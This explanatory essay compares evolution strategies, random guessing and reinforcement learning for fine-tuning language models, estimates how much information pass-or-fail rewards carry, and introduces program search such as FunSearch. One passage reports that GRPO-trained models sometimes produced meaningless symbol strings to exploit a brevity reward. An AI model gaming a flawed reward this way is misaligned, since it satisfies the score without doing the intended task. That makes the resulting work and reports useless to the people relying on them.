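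### Thirty copies against reinforcement learning

*Pretraining* teaches a language model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and *fine-tuning* adapts the model to particular tasks. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 can be combined to make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

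Their program makes 30 copies of the model each round and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every parameter of each copy. The copies answer training questions, always choosing the most likely next token, so any difference in score comes from the noise in the parameters. The program then combines the copies' noise into an update to the model, weighting each copy by how many standard deviations its score is above or below the round's average. A run has 500 rounds, or 15,000 trials. The method needs no backpropagation and can regenerate the noise from a stored seed, so it takes little more memory than running the model.

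Qiu and colleagues compared this with PPO and GRPO, two widely used reinforcement-learning methods. Both pick the model's tokens partly at random, then use backpropagation to make the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. They allowed every method the same number of scored answers. Qwen-2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, solved 10.0% of the test puzzles before fine-tuning, 32.5% after the best reinforcement-learning run and 60.5% after ES. Across seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, ES raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 21.4 for the better GRPO set-up. In most cases ES matched reinforcement learning's accuracy with less than a fifth as many scored answers.

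All the ES runs used the same settings, whereas the researchers tried four combinations of settings for each model and reinforcement-learning method and kept the best. Four is a small number for methods that the researchers themselves say hardly learn unless the settings are right, although they considered this extra tuning generous to reinforcement learning.

Two later papers repeated parts of the comparison. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) gave each method roughly equal compute, which favours ES because by their count GRPO uses four times as much compute per answer. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave both methods the same number of answers and reported the highest accuracy reached during training. The table shows percentage accuracy on Countdown, with the best reinforcement-learning result first and the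 ES result second.

| Model | Qiu and colleagues | Gan and Isola | Abdi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.5 / 14.4 | 14.8 / 14.9 | |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 14.8 / 37.3 | 27.5 / 44.2 | 56.4 / 53.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 32.5 / 60.5 | 35.3 / 55.6 | |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 14.5 / 16.8 | | 37.6 / 15.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.3 / 61.2 | 10.0 / 60.3 | |

The ES results for a given model differ by at most 16 points between papers, while the reinforcement-learning results differ by up to 42. Llama-3.1-8B gained more than 40 points from reinforcement learning in one paper and nothing in another. This difference in spread supports Qiu and colleagues' claim that ES is easier to set up, but not the large margins they found. They also presented the smallest Qwen model as one that only ES could improve, but Gan and Isola got the same accuracy from it with PPO. Abdi and colleagues compared ES and GRPO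 on two models and four tasks, and GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight cases, mostly by 3 or 4 points.

ES has at least one sensitive setting of its own, the amount of noise. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) used a faster variant of ES on models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Raising the noise from 0.001 to 0.004 cut the average reward by 70% to 100%.

### Good models close to the starting point

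Gan and Isola argue that better versions of a large pretrained model are so common in its neighbourhood that random guessing can find them. They define the *solution density* for a task as

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m].

Here θ denotes the pretrained parameters, ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 in each parameter, s is the score on the task, and m is the required margin of improvement. If 60 out of 1,000 noisy copies score at least 5 points higher than the original, the density for a margin of 5 points is 6%.

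In Qwen-2.5 models, the share of noisy copies that at least matched the original rose with model size. Between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, it rose from 0% to 64% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and from 8% to 60% on Countdown. The top figures are not far above chance, since about half the copies would match or beat the original if scores varied only by luck. But the share that beat the original by at least 5 points also rose steadily with model size. The improved copies were mostly specialists, since the noise that helped most on one task tended to hurt on others.

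Gan and Isola tested how far guessing can go with a method they call RandOpt. It makes 5,000 noisy copies of the model, scores each on 200 training examples, and keeps the best 50, which answer each test question by majority vote. RandOpt runs for only one round, so the search has a width of 5,000 and a depth of one. With Qwen-2.5-3B, it solved 58.4% of the Countdown puzzles. ES reached 55.6% with almost the same number of trials, using 30 copies in each of 167 rounds.

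The vote gives RandOpt an advantage. When ES also used a vote, it reached 61.9% on the same model. With voting for both methods, RandOpt scored higher on four of the six models tested on Countdown, and ES on two. In animal breeding, many successive rounds of selection easily beat a single large one, because gains build on one another. The near tie between RandOpt and ES suggests that both mostly find improvements that already exist near the starting point. Gan and Isola saw RandOpt's gains level off as they added guesses, and they suspect that larger improvements lie further away, where guessing would stop working.

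RandOpt can be fast because the copies can be tested in parallel. On a cluster of 200 processors, 2,000 guesses took 3.2 minutes and brought OLMo3, a 7-billion-parameter model, to 70% on Countdown. The same model scores about 65% without fine-tuning, however, so most of that result came from pretraining. Running 50 copies for every question takes about 50 times as much computation as running one, but a single model can be trained on the copies' answers. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 58.8% to 74.9%, close to the 76.4% reached when the copies vote.

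Part of the gain came from better answer formatting. Gan and Isola regraded Qwen-2.5-3B's GSM8K answers with a checker that also required the right format. RandOpt gained 19.0 points on questions the original model had solved but formatted wrongly, and 12.3 points on questions it had got wrong. Much of GRPO's improvement on this test also came from formatting.

RandOpt's accuracy stayed near zero on models without pretraining, whatever their size. GPT-2, which is pretrained but has only about 0.1 billion parameters, didn't improve either. Gan and Isola reproduced the effect in a small network that predicts how a curve continues. They made 1,000 noisy copies of the network and tested them on a straight line. When the network was untrained, the noise hardly changed its predictions, and none of the copies came close. When it had trained on waves, lines and several other shapes, the copies continued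 the line in many different ways, and some were right. When it had trained only on straight lines, the original was already nearly perfect. In this toy case, good copies were common only if the network had learned from varied data, but nobody has shown that the same cause operates in language models.

A related explanation is that few directions in parameter space matter for a given task. Gan and Isola cite a 2026 paper by Liang and colleagues, which found that a few directions account for most of the reward improvement during fine-tuning. They also cite an experiment in which a model learned mathematical reasoning through changes to only 13 parameters. If the effective dimension were 100 instead of 7 billion, a round of 30 perturbations would make about 23% as much progress as a gradient step. The two explanations are compatible, because random noise nearly always includes some movement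 in a useful direction, and the rest does little harm.

### Progress when every copy is worse

ES can keep improving a model after its copies stop beating it, which suggests that it does more than find good copies and move towards them. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) scored the unperturbed parent along with its 30 copies in every round. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B for 500 rounds on small sudoku puzzles and, in a separate run, on Countdown. At first, a good share of the copies beat the parent. Partway through training that share fell to zero, yet the parent went on improving. The same happened with another 7-billion-parameter model, and with a 60,000-parameter network that learned to recognise handwritten digits from a random start.

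Dailey and colleagues attribute the paradox to the geometry of high-dimensional space. In 7 billion dimensions, the random perturbations are all about 84 units long at the usual noise level, differing by roughly one part in 100,000. Once the parent has been trained to score well, moving that far in nearly any direction lowers the score, and by a similar amount for every copy. Suppose the parent solves 70% of the puzzles and its copies solve between 58% and 62%. The copy at 62% is worse than the parent, but its noise points in a better direction than the noise of the copy at 58%. ES compares the copies only with one another, so the shared drop in score cancels out.

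They tested this by moving partly trained models various distances in 300 random directions. Directions that did relatively well at long distances mostly did relatively well at short distances too, even when every copy moved a long distance was worse than the parent.

With so few copies, most of each step goes sideways instead of along the gradient. Dailey and colleagues calculated the two parts for a straight slope with exact scores. With d parameters, N copies and a step size of α, one round moves the model by

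α in the useful direction and α × √((d − 1)/N) sideways.

For 7 billion parameters and 30 copies, the square root is about 15,000, so the model moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every useful unit. This ratio is calculated from the formula rather than measured, and it is a minimum because curvature and noisy scores reduce the useful movement. Measurements do support the estimate of irrelevant movement. Dailey and colleagues cite *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, which found that the total distance models travelled during ES training was within a few percent of what a random walk predicts.

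The formula also shows why a weighted average of all the copies works better than following only the best one. On a straight slope, the best of 30 copies has moved about 2.04 units in the useful direction and √d units sideways. The weighted average of all 30 moves √30, or about 5.5, units in the useful direction for every √d units sideways, which is 2.7 times better. When Dailey and colleagues followed only the best copy's direction in each round, with the step scaled down to normal size, the model improved, but clearly less than with the weighted average.

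So much sideways movement is affordable only if the landscape is nearly flat in most directions. Their formula for the expected gain in one round is, in simplified form,

gain ≈ α × A − α² × T/(2N),

where A depends on the slope and on how clearly the scores reveal it. T is the effective dimension, the sum of the curvatures in all directions.

The number of copies affects only the second term, the loss from the sideways part of the step, which is divided by the number of copies. Suppose the useful part raises accuracy by 1 point and the sideways part, with a single copy, lowers it by 10 points. With ten copies the two cancel out. With 30 copies the model gains 0.67 points per round, and with 300 it gains 0.97. The measured gain per round on the sudoku task followed this pattern and levelled off at around 30 copies.

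This plateau applies to a fixed step size. According to the same formula, the best step size and the gain it brings both grow in proportion to the number of copies, until the steps become too long for the approximation to hold. Thirty copies are therefore enough for short steps, but they don't replace a gradient.

Kaya and Hashemi also found in experiments that extra rounds helped much more than extra perturbations per round. Their starting method scores each perturbation and its mirror image. They replaced the mirror image's score with the average score of the other copies, so the same number of trials could cover twice as many perturbations. This halved the squared error of the gradient estimate, but with the step size unchanged, it made a measurable difference to the final result in only one of 14 fine-tuning settings. When they kept the number of perturbations the same and used the time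 saved for extra rounds, results improved significantly in 11 of the 14. A model with 14 billion parameters reached 79.1% on GSM8K, compared with 71.2% for the original method in the same time.

Reducing the noise enough for some copies to beat the parent slows the search. When Dailey and colleagues trained the sudoku model with a tenth and a quarter of the usual noise, more copies outscored the parent, but the parent improved much less. Tiny changes to the parameters make the score jump erratically, and over short distances these jumps hide the slope.

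### Damage to other skills

The sideways movement does little harm to performance on the task that supplies the scores, but it can harm other abilities, which the scores don't measure. Abdi and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B on Countdown and regularly tested it on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short text. With ES, the model got close to its best Countdown accuracy after about 200 rounds, but its HellaSwag accuracy kept falling after that and ended about 10% below its peak. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable.

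After 500 rounds, ES had also moved the model's parameters about a thousand times as far from their starting point as GRPO had. ES changed nearly all of the parameters, while GRPO left around 95% of them almost untouched. With the settings of Qiu and colleagues, the random-walk formula predicts that a typical parameter drifts by about 0.002 in 500 rounds, twice the noise that the program adds to a single copy. Selection corrects drift that lowers the Countdown score, but that score doesn't measure damage to other skills. This would explain why forgetting continued after Countdown accuracy had levelled off. More copies per round would reduce the drift. Abdi and colleagues tested only one model and one older skill.

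Qiu and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion in a narrower test. They rewarded Qwen-2.5-7B for giving short answers, using only two training questions, then measured how far its answers to eight other questions had moved from the original model's. At a similar reward, the divergence was about half as large with ES as with GRPO, which they took as a sign that ES preserves more of a model's abilities. A test with eight simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, could easily miss the kind of loss that Abdi and colleagues found.

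In the same experiment, ES handled a flawed reward better than GRPO did. When GRPO had little or no penalty for moving away from the original model, it sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols, which earned a high reward for brevity. ES never did this, even though it had no such penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest this is because ES raises the average score of many randomly altered copies of the model, and a trick that works only at exact parameter values adds little to that average. The comparison covered a single task, with four runs per setting.

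### Training without a pretrained model

Thirty copies may be enough to adjust a pretrained model, but training a language model from scratch has taken far more copies. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* describes the largest attempt and introduces EGGROLL, a faster variant of ES. Ordinary ES needs a separate random number for every parameter of every copy. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, that is almost 17 million numbers per copy. EGGROLL instead draws two lists of 4,096 numbers and multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. All the copies can then share the main calculation, and each adds only a correction that takes little compute. With large populations, this makes training billion-parameter models about a hundred times faster than with ordinary ES.

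Such restricted noise costs almost nothing in accuracy. Kaya and Hashemi proved that if the landscape is locally a straight slope, the squared error of the gradient estimate for a layer with m inputs and n outputs is

(m × n + 1 + 2(m + n + 1))/N

times the squared length of the gradient, where N is the number of perturbations. Ordinary ES has the same error without the last term in the numerator. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, the last term increases the error by only 0.098%. The main obstacle remains the product m × n. Even a million perturbations leave a squared error about 16 times the squared length of the gradient, and so an alignment of just 0.24.

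The EGGROLL team trained a small language model, with six layers of width 256, to predict text one character at a time. They designed it to use only whole numbers between −127 and 127, so it takes little compute to run but is unsuitable for ordinary gradient descent. Each round used 16 passages of text, and the number of copies of the model ranged from 2 to 1,048,576. Runs with two copies did much worse than runs with more copies given the same text. The best run reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 8 for choosing at random among all possible bytes.

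A conventional network of the same depth and width reached 3.58 bits with gradient descent, so ES did slightly better on the same amount of text per round. But the largest ES run used about 180 times as many processor-hours. The comparison also favored ES because the conventional network was trained with plain gradient descent, not the better-performing adaptive versions that developers normally use. The result shows that ES can train a language model from scratch and can get more out of limited text by using more compute, but not that it is a practical substitute for gradients in pretraining.

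On pretrained models, the same method looks much stronger. Given equal time on one processor, it brought a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 35% on Countdown, compared with 23% for GRPO. ES stores no gradients, so the processor could generate 1,024 answers at once, compared with 64 under GRPO. A 14-billion-parameter model improved from 7% to 33% on the 2025 problems of AIME, a demanding school mathematics competition, after 12 hours on 32 processors. On Qwen models, the method only roughly matched GRPO.

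The number of trials varies far more with the starting point than with the search method. On a well-pretrained model, ES, reinforcement learning and even random guessing often score within a few points of each other when well tuned. Without pretraining, guessing achieves almost nothing, and ES benefits from populations thousands of times larger. Task difficulty also matters, since 16 copies per round were enough to train the small digit-recognition network from a random start.

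Choosing one copy out of 5,000 takes at most log₂ 5,000, or 12.3 bits of information. Gan and Isola found that the single best copy, without any voting, did substantially better than the original Qwen-2.5-1.5B on Countdown and three other sets of maths problems. Twelve bits are far too few to describe how to solve such problems, so the selection can only have found a version of the model in which abilities learned during pretraining work better. The model learned those abilities using gradients.

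## How much a model learns from one reward

A pass-or-fail reward gives a language model at most one bit of information per attempt, even if the attempt runs to a million tokens. Pretraining can provide several bits with every token. Yet reward training has brought large gains in mathematics and programming, often within a few thousand steps. It works this well only when the model can already solve some of the problems, since a model that solves none learns almost nothing from the reward.

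### From rollout to update

Researchers call one complete attempt at a task a *rollout*. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) starts from a typical set-up, a variant of the GRPO method. In each round, the model receives 48 maths problems and writes 16 rollouts for each, a total of 768. Each rollout contains up to about 12,000 tokens of reasoning, followed by a solution. A program compares the final answer with the correct one and returns a pass or a fail.

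The training program compares each rollout with the others on the same problem. It scores a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's *advantage*. If 4 of the 16 rollouts pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing rollout has an advantage of 1.73 and each failing one has an advantage of −0.58.

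Backpropagation then finds the parameter changes that would make each token in a rollout more likely, and the program multiplies these changes by the rollout's advantage. The combined update makes successful rollouts more likely and failed ones less likely. All the tokens in a rollout share the same advantage, so the update also reinforces any mistakes in a successful rollout. Over many rollouts, helpful steps appear more often in successes than in failures, and the effects of irrelevant steps roughly cancel out.

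The reward has no useful gradient, so backpropagation can compute only how to make a rollout more likely. Whether that would be an improvement depends on the reward. Evolution strategies use the same rewards without backpropagation.

### Bits from an answer and bits from a verdict

Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question with probability p. An example that includes the answer teaches it −log₂ p bits. A verdict on its own attempt teaches it, on average, at most the entropy of p:

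H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

| Chance of success, p | Bits from seeing the answer | Bits from a verdict, at most | Chance that 16 rollouts include both a pass and a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10.0 | 0.011 | 1.6% |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.081 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 81% |

At a success rate of one in a thousand, the answer provides almost 900 times as much information as the verdict, while at 50% each provides one bit.

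On average, a model learns at least as much from seeing the correct answer as from a verdict on its attempt, because anyone who knows the answer can work out the verdict. If a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and these are accurate, it learns an average of 1.49 bits from seeing the answer and 0.91 bits from a verdict on a randomly chosen attempt. The last row seems to show that a model can learn more from a verdict because it compares the average for verdicts with a single case for answers, in which the correct answer is the one the model expected. When a model that is right 90% of the time is wrong, the correct answer is a much bigger surprise.

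Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* gives a short proof that the limit applies to the update itself. An update is the product of the advantage and a list of slopes. The slopes depend only on the model and what it wrote, not on the reward, so all the information about the reward comes through the advantage, which carries about one bit for a pass-or-fail reward. By this count, a run with 10,000 problems and 32 rollouts per problem supplies at most 320,000 bits. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero on 5.3 million rollouts, which supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or two-thirds of a megabyte.

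The proof covers only methods that multiply slopes by a reward in this way. Thinking Machines Lab points out that an algorithm that also learned to predict the results of its actions could get much more information from each rollout.

### One bit per million tokens

The philosopher Toby Ord extended the argument to the length of a rollout in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but he estimates that a model gains about 3 bits per token during most of pretraining. Early reasoning models wrote more than 10,000 tokens per attempt, so a pass or fail result gave them less than 0.0001 bits per token.

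Longer tasks reduce the figure further. In one set of tests, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, allowed OpenAI's o3 model about 16 million tokens per task. Ord guesses that the model needed to write about a million tokens per attempt. Training on such tasks would yield less than one bit per million generated tokens, so he estimates that it would provide roughly a millionth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining.

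The estimate assumes a single pass-or-fail reward at the end and uses that guess for the length of a rollout. It also compares upper limits, which Ord warns models may not reach. A score for partial success could carry more than one bit, although he doubts that a model could use more than a few bits.

The figure of 3 bits per token is uncertain too. Ord checked it against GPT-4, which he estimates has 10^12 parameters and was trained on 10^13 tokens. A model of that size could store 3 bits per token if each parameter held about 30 bits. Thinking Machines Lab cites research showing that networks store about 2 bits per parameter, which would allow only 0.2 bits per token. Pretraining would then provide about 200,000 times as much information per token as rewards for million-token rollouts, instead of 3 million times as much.

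The gap is wider when measured per hour of processor time, because generating text one token at a time uses processors inefficiently. In a standard run, Khatri and colleagues assigned 64 of their 80 processors to generating rollouts and 16 to updating the model. In its cost estimates, the research group Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning uses 5% to 20% of a processor's peak speed, and pretraining 15% to 35%.

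### A million times the compute

Ord's other estimate concerns compute instead of information. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he calculated that reinforcement learning would need about a million times as much compute to produce a gain like that from one GPT generation to the next. The calculation has three steps:

- Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before.
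- Two earlier studies estimated that matching a 100-fold increase in training compute takes about 1,000 times as much compute when the model answers questions, for example through longer reasoning.
- OpenAI's charts for its o1 and o3 models suggest that reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as longer reasoning. Going from 20% to 80% on the AIME mathematics competition takes about 100 times as much reasoning, or 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

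A thousand is three factors of ten, so doubling their number gives six, or a million.

Small errors in these steps change the result a lot. If a 100-fold increase in pretraining were worth only a 100-fold increase in reasoning, the result would be 10,000. If reinforcement learning needed 1.5 times as many factors of ten instead of twice as many, it would be about 30,000. The inputs are also weak, because the training curves come from one company and one type of test, and one of the two earlier studies was about board games.

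Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* accepts that longer reasoning is often the more efficient choice for tasks a model can already solve. But it argues that the data on reinforcement learning are limited and that the method has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. It adds that reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve tasks it could not have solved before with any amount of reasoning.

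Ord writes that his two estimates fit together, but the shortage of information doesn't explain the million-fold increase. If rewards always provided a millionth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining, reward training would need more compute at every stage, but a tenfold increase would help just as much as in pretraining. Returns would diminish faster only if each unit of compute provided less information as training went on, which happens when rollouts get longer. If their length grows in proportion to the number of rollouts so far, 100 times the compute produces only ten times as many rollouts. A gain that takes a tenfold increase in compute in pretraining would then take a 100-fold increase in reward training, whereas Ord's estimate implies a 1,000-fold increase.

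### Why a few bits can be enough

Most of the information in pretraining text has little to do with any particular task. A model that learns to predict a web page has to learn about its spelling, its style and its author's opinions, while a reward for solving equations depends only on whether the model solved them. Ord accepts that such a reward may be worth more than the exact wording of a hasty online comment.

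*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) tested how little a model needs to store to benefit from rewards. The researchers froze all the parameters of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained just 13 new numbers, each of which controls a fixed random pattern of changes to the network. At 16 bits per number, everything the model learned had to fit into 26 bytes. Training used 7,500 school maths problems from GSM8K, with four rollouts per problem and three passes through the set, so the rewards could supply at most 90,000 bits.

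Reward training raised accuracy on new problems from 76% to 91% by adjusting 13 numbers, and to 95% by adjusting 120. Training on worked solutions reached 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. It needed 100 to 1,000 times as many trained numbers to match the results of reward training.

Morris and colleagues suggest that a model trained on a worked solution has to store irrelevant details, such as the choice of words, along with the method, because it can't tell them apart. In reward training, the irrelevant details vary from one rollout to the next, so only the features linked to success accumulate. But the model didn't write the worked solutions in this test, and the researchers note that training it on its own outputs might give different results.

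The rise from 76% to 91% probably overstates how much the model learned from training 13 numbers. In other tests, with a different training and evaluation set-up, the same model scored 88.2% before training and 91.8% after training 13 numbers. The low starting score in the first tests may be partly due to how they presented questions or graded answers. The benefit was clearer on harder problems. Across six sets of maths problems, training 13 numbers raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion parameters. Qwen models needed fewer trained numbers than Llama models, perhaps because their pretraining data included similar problems.

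A 26-byte change is too small to memorise the answers to thousands of problems. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the same technique to derive guarantees about performance on new problems. In a simple version of such a guarantee, a change of k bits trained on n randomly chosen problems has a true accuracy at most

√((k × ln 2 + ln 20)/(2n))

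below its training accuracy, with 95% confidence. For 208 bits and 7,500 problems, that is about 10 percentage points. The guarantee fails if the starting model has already seen the problems.

These results are compatible with Ord's explanation for the success of reward training. Ord thinks models learn narrow skills in great depth from rewards and get their breadth from pretraining. His examples include a system that played Go better than any human but couldn't play noughts and crosses against a child. The main open question is how many tasks need their own rewards, and how much training on one task helps with the others.

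### Choosing problems the model can sometimes solve

Both sides accept that reward training needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds. If every rollout fails, all the advantages are zero and the model doesn't change. An untrained model that chose at random from 100,000 tokens would need about 300,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of picking a particular token. Even once its success rate reached one in 1,000, each reward would give it only about 0.011 bits of information.

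Learning from examples gets a model past this stage. Khatri and colleagues trained their model on 32 billion tokens of worked reasoning, counting repeats, before they used any rewards. By comparison, a thousand rounds of 768 rollouts supply at most 768,000 bits of reward.

Problems that are too easy also waste rollouts. If the model solves a problem 99% of the time, 85% of groups of 16 rollouts contain no failures, so the model learns nothing from them. Developers can respond with a *curriculum*, which changes the problems as the model improves. Khatri and colleagues permanently removed any problem once the model solved it at least 90% of the time, which raised the level at which performance eventually settled. Excluding groups with identical results from each update had a similar effect.

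At the other extreme, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, trained a model on problems it had failed 128 times in a row. Such problems aren't necessarily hopeless, since a model with a 0.1% chance of success on each try fails 128 times in a row 88% of the time. Training only on these problems made the model considerably worse at easier ones. When half of the training problems were ones it solved 30% to 60% of the time, it kept most of its earlier ability and did only slightly worse on the hard problems. Adding even easier problems didn't help.

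### How to divide a budget of rollouts

A developer with a fixed number of rollouts must divide them among problems per round, rollouts per problem and successive rounds. Cheng and colleagues used about 120,000 processor-hours to compare ways to do this on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. With little compute, few rollouts per problem and many rounds worked best. With more compute, the best number of rollouts per problem rose, then levelled off at about 512 on problems the model initially solved 30% to 60% of the time. The number of problems per round mattered much less, as long as it wasn't too small.

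On the easier problems, extra rollouts mainly made the model more reliable, so all four of its attempts succeeded more often. On problems the model had initially solved at most once in 16 attempts, they mainly increased the share it could solve at least once in four.

The best group size was smaller for the harder problems. Large groups used most of their rollouts on problems the model never solved, while smaller groups left enough compute for more rounds, in which the model could build on its successes.

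For a single problem, theory favours more rounds over larger groups. Cheng and colleagues think larger groups do better in practice because an update that helps with one problem can make the model worse at another. Progress was more even across problems when each had more rollouts. Having fewer problems also limits the useful group size. With 500 problems instead of 6,000, the best size stopped rising at 256, and at 512 the model overfitted and did worse on new problems.

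### Curves with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues used over 400,000 processor-hours to measure how performance rises with reinforcement-learning compute. They tested each model on 1,000 problems kept out of training, and fitted the pass rate R with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, R₀ the starting pass rate and A the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In the longest run, a model with 8 billion parameters trained for 100,000 processor-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run gave a ceiling of 64.5% and a B of 1.70, and closely predicted the second half. A power law, the usual curve for pretraining, wrongly predicted that the pass rate would eventually reach 100%.

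With B at 1.70, going from 20% to 80% of the total gain takes about five times as much compute. Another fivefold increase reaches 98%, and more compute adds almost nothing. This supports the view that a capable model learns quickly from rewards, but it also shows that training the same model on the same problems soon stops improving it.

Ord's figure of 10,000 times the compute to go from 20% to 80% on AIME implies a much flatter curve than the one Khatri and colleagues found. But Ord's figure measures the score itself instead of a share of the possible gain. It also draws on two successive OpenAI models, whose problems and methods may have differed, while Khatri and colleagues kept the model and the problems fixed. Still, the contrast is a reason not to treat either slope as a general law of reinforcement learning.

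The ceiling can be raised. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Allowing up to 32,000 tokens per rollout instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but raised final performance. A larger model, Llama-4 Scout, surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Better pretraining can therefore help a model improve more from each reward, even though the reward still carries no more than one bit.

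### Learning from rewards alone

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents from scratch, with no pretraining, in two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. These games award points during play, and the agents also learn to predict their future points, so the agents get more information per episode than a single pass or fail would provide.

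The average game score was hard to predict from smaller runs, so Zheng and colleagues compared agents with one another on 1,024 reserved game levels, counting the higher score on each level as a win. They calculated Elo ratings from the results, as in chess. Each tenfold increase in compute added about 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, so the agent with ten times the compute would win on about 80% of levels in Starpilot and 78% in Craftax.

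They fitted this trend to runs of up to 10^17 arithmetic operations. At 10^18 operations, it predicted the best agents' ratings to within 45 points. At 10^19, the agents fell about 80 points short of the prediction in both games, roughly a third of the gain expected from a tenfold increase in operations. The trend may be starting to flatten, but the evidence is only one run of that size in each of two games, repeated with ten random seeds.

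The largest Craftax agent scored 54.0% after training on 135 billion frames of play, while the previous best agent scored 20.6% after 4 billion. Zheng and colleagues were trying to save compute, not data, so the task may not require so many frames. Even so, the scale is far larger than that of the 90,000 short rollouts that improved a pretrained model's arithmetic.

Progress in Craftax was also uneven. At one stage, agents learned to enter a dungeon and stopped fighting enemies, although fighting still earned points. They had replaced one skill with another, so they didn't need a larger network. A smaller model temporarily did better than a larger one because it could train on more gameplay with the same compute. Zheng and colleagues concluded that there may be no single scaling law that holds for every environment.

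### How much compute developers spend on rewards

AI companies rarely publish how much compute they use for reinforcement learning, but its share of training compute has grown quickly. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek used 100,000 processor-hours for R1-Zero, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3. In July 2025, xAI showed a chart suggesting that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a second-hand source, the coding company Cursor has disclosed that its Composer 1.5 model used more compute for reinforcement learning than its base model had used for pretraining.

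The results suggest that this use of compute has been worthwhile. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from later training. A post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* notes that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast on an index of benchmark results in 2024, and Anthropic's did in late 2025. It suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning caused both changes, and that Anthropic adopted it later. Others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to its use of AI agents in its own research.

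These gains at first added little to total training compute because reinforcement learning started from such a small share of it. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, from 1% of pretraining compute to 10%, raises the total by only about 9%. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. In November 2025, he expected one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before reinforcement learning became too expensive to expand much further. He took the return on each unit of compute as given, but Khatri and colleagues found that it also depends on the training method, the length of the rollouts and the starting model.

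## Program search with language models proposing the changes

A trained language model can also drive a search by writing the candidates, without any change to its own parameters. Since 2023, researchers have used this method to set mathematical records and to write programs that run faster than experts' versions. The number of trials in a search has fallen from millions to thousands or hundreds. Much of that reduction comes from what the model learned in pretraining. The evolutionary part of the search helps a lot on some problems and almost not at all on others.

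### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch. The user supplies a program with one function to improve and an evaluator that scores any version of that function. In each round, FunSearch draws two versions from an archive, favouring high scores and short code, and puts them in a prompt with the lower-scoring one first. A language model writes a new version, the evaluator runs it, and FunSearch adds it to the archive if it works.

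FunSearch divides its archive into separate groups, called islands, so that one mediocre idea can't dominate the search. Every four hours, it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island.

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. In the eight-dimensional version, each point is a list of eight digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and the task is to collect as many points as possible with no three in a line. FunSearch found a program that builds a set of 512 points, larger than any known before. Only 4 of 140 runs found it, and the results took around a million samples from the model.

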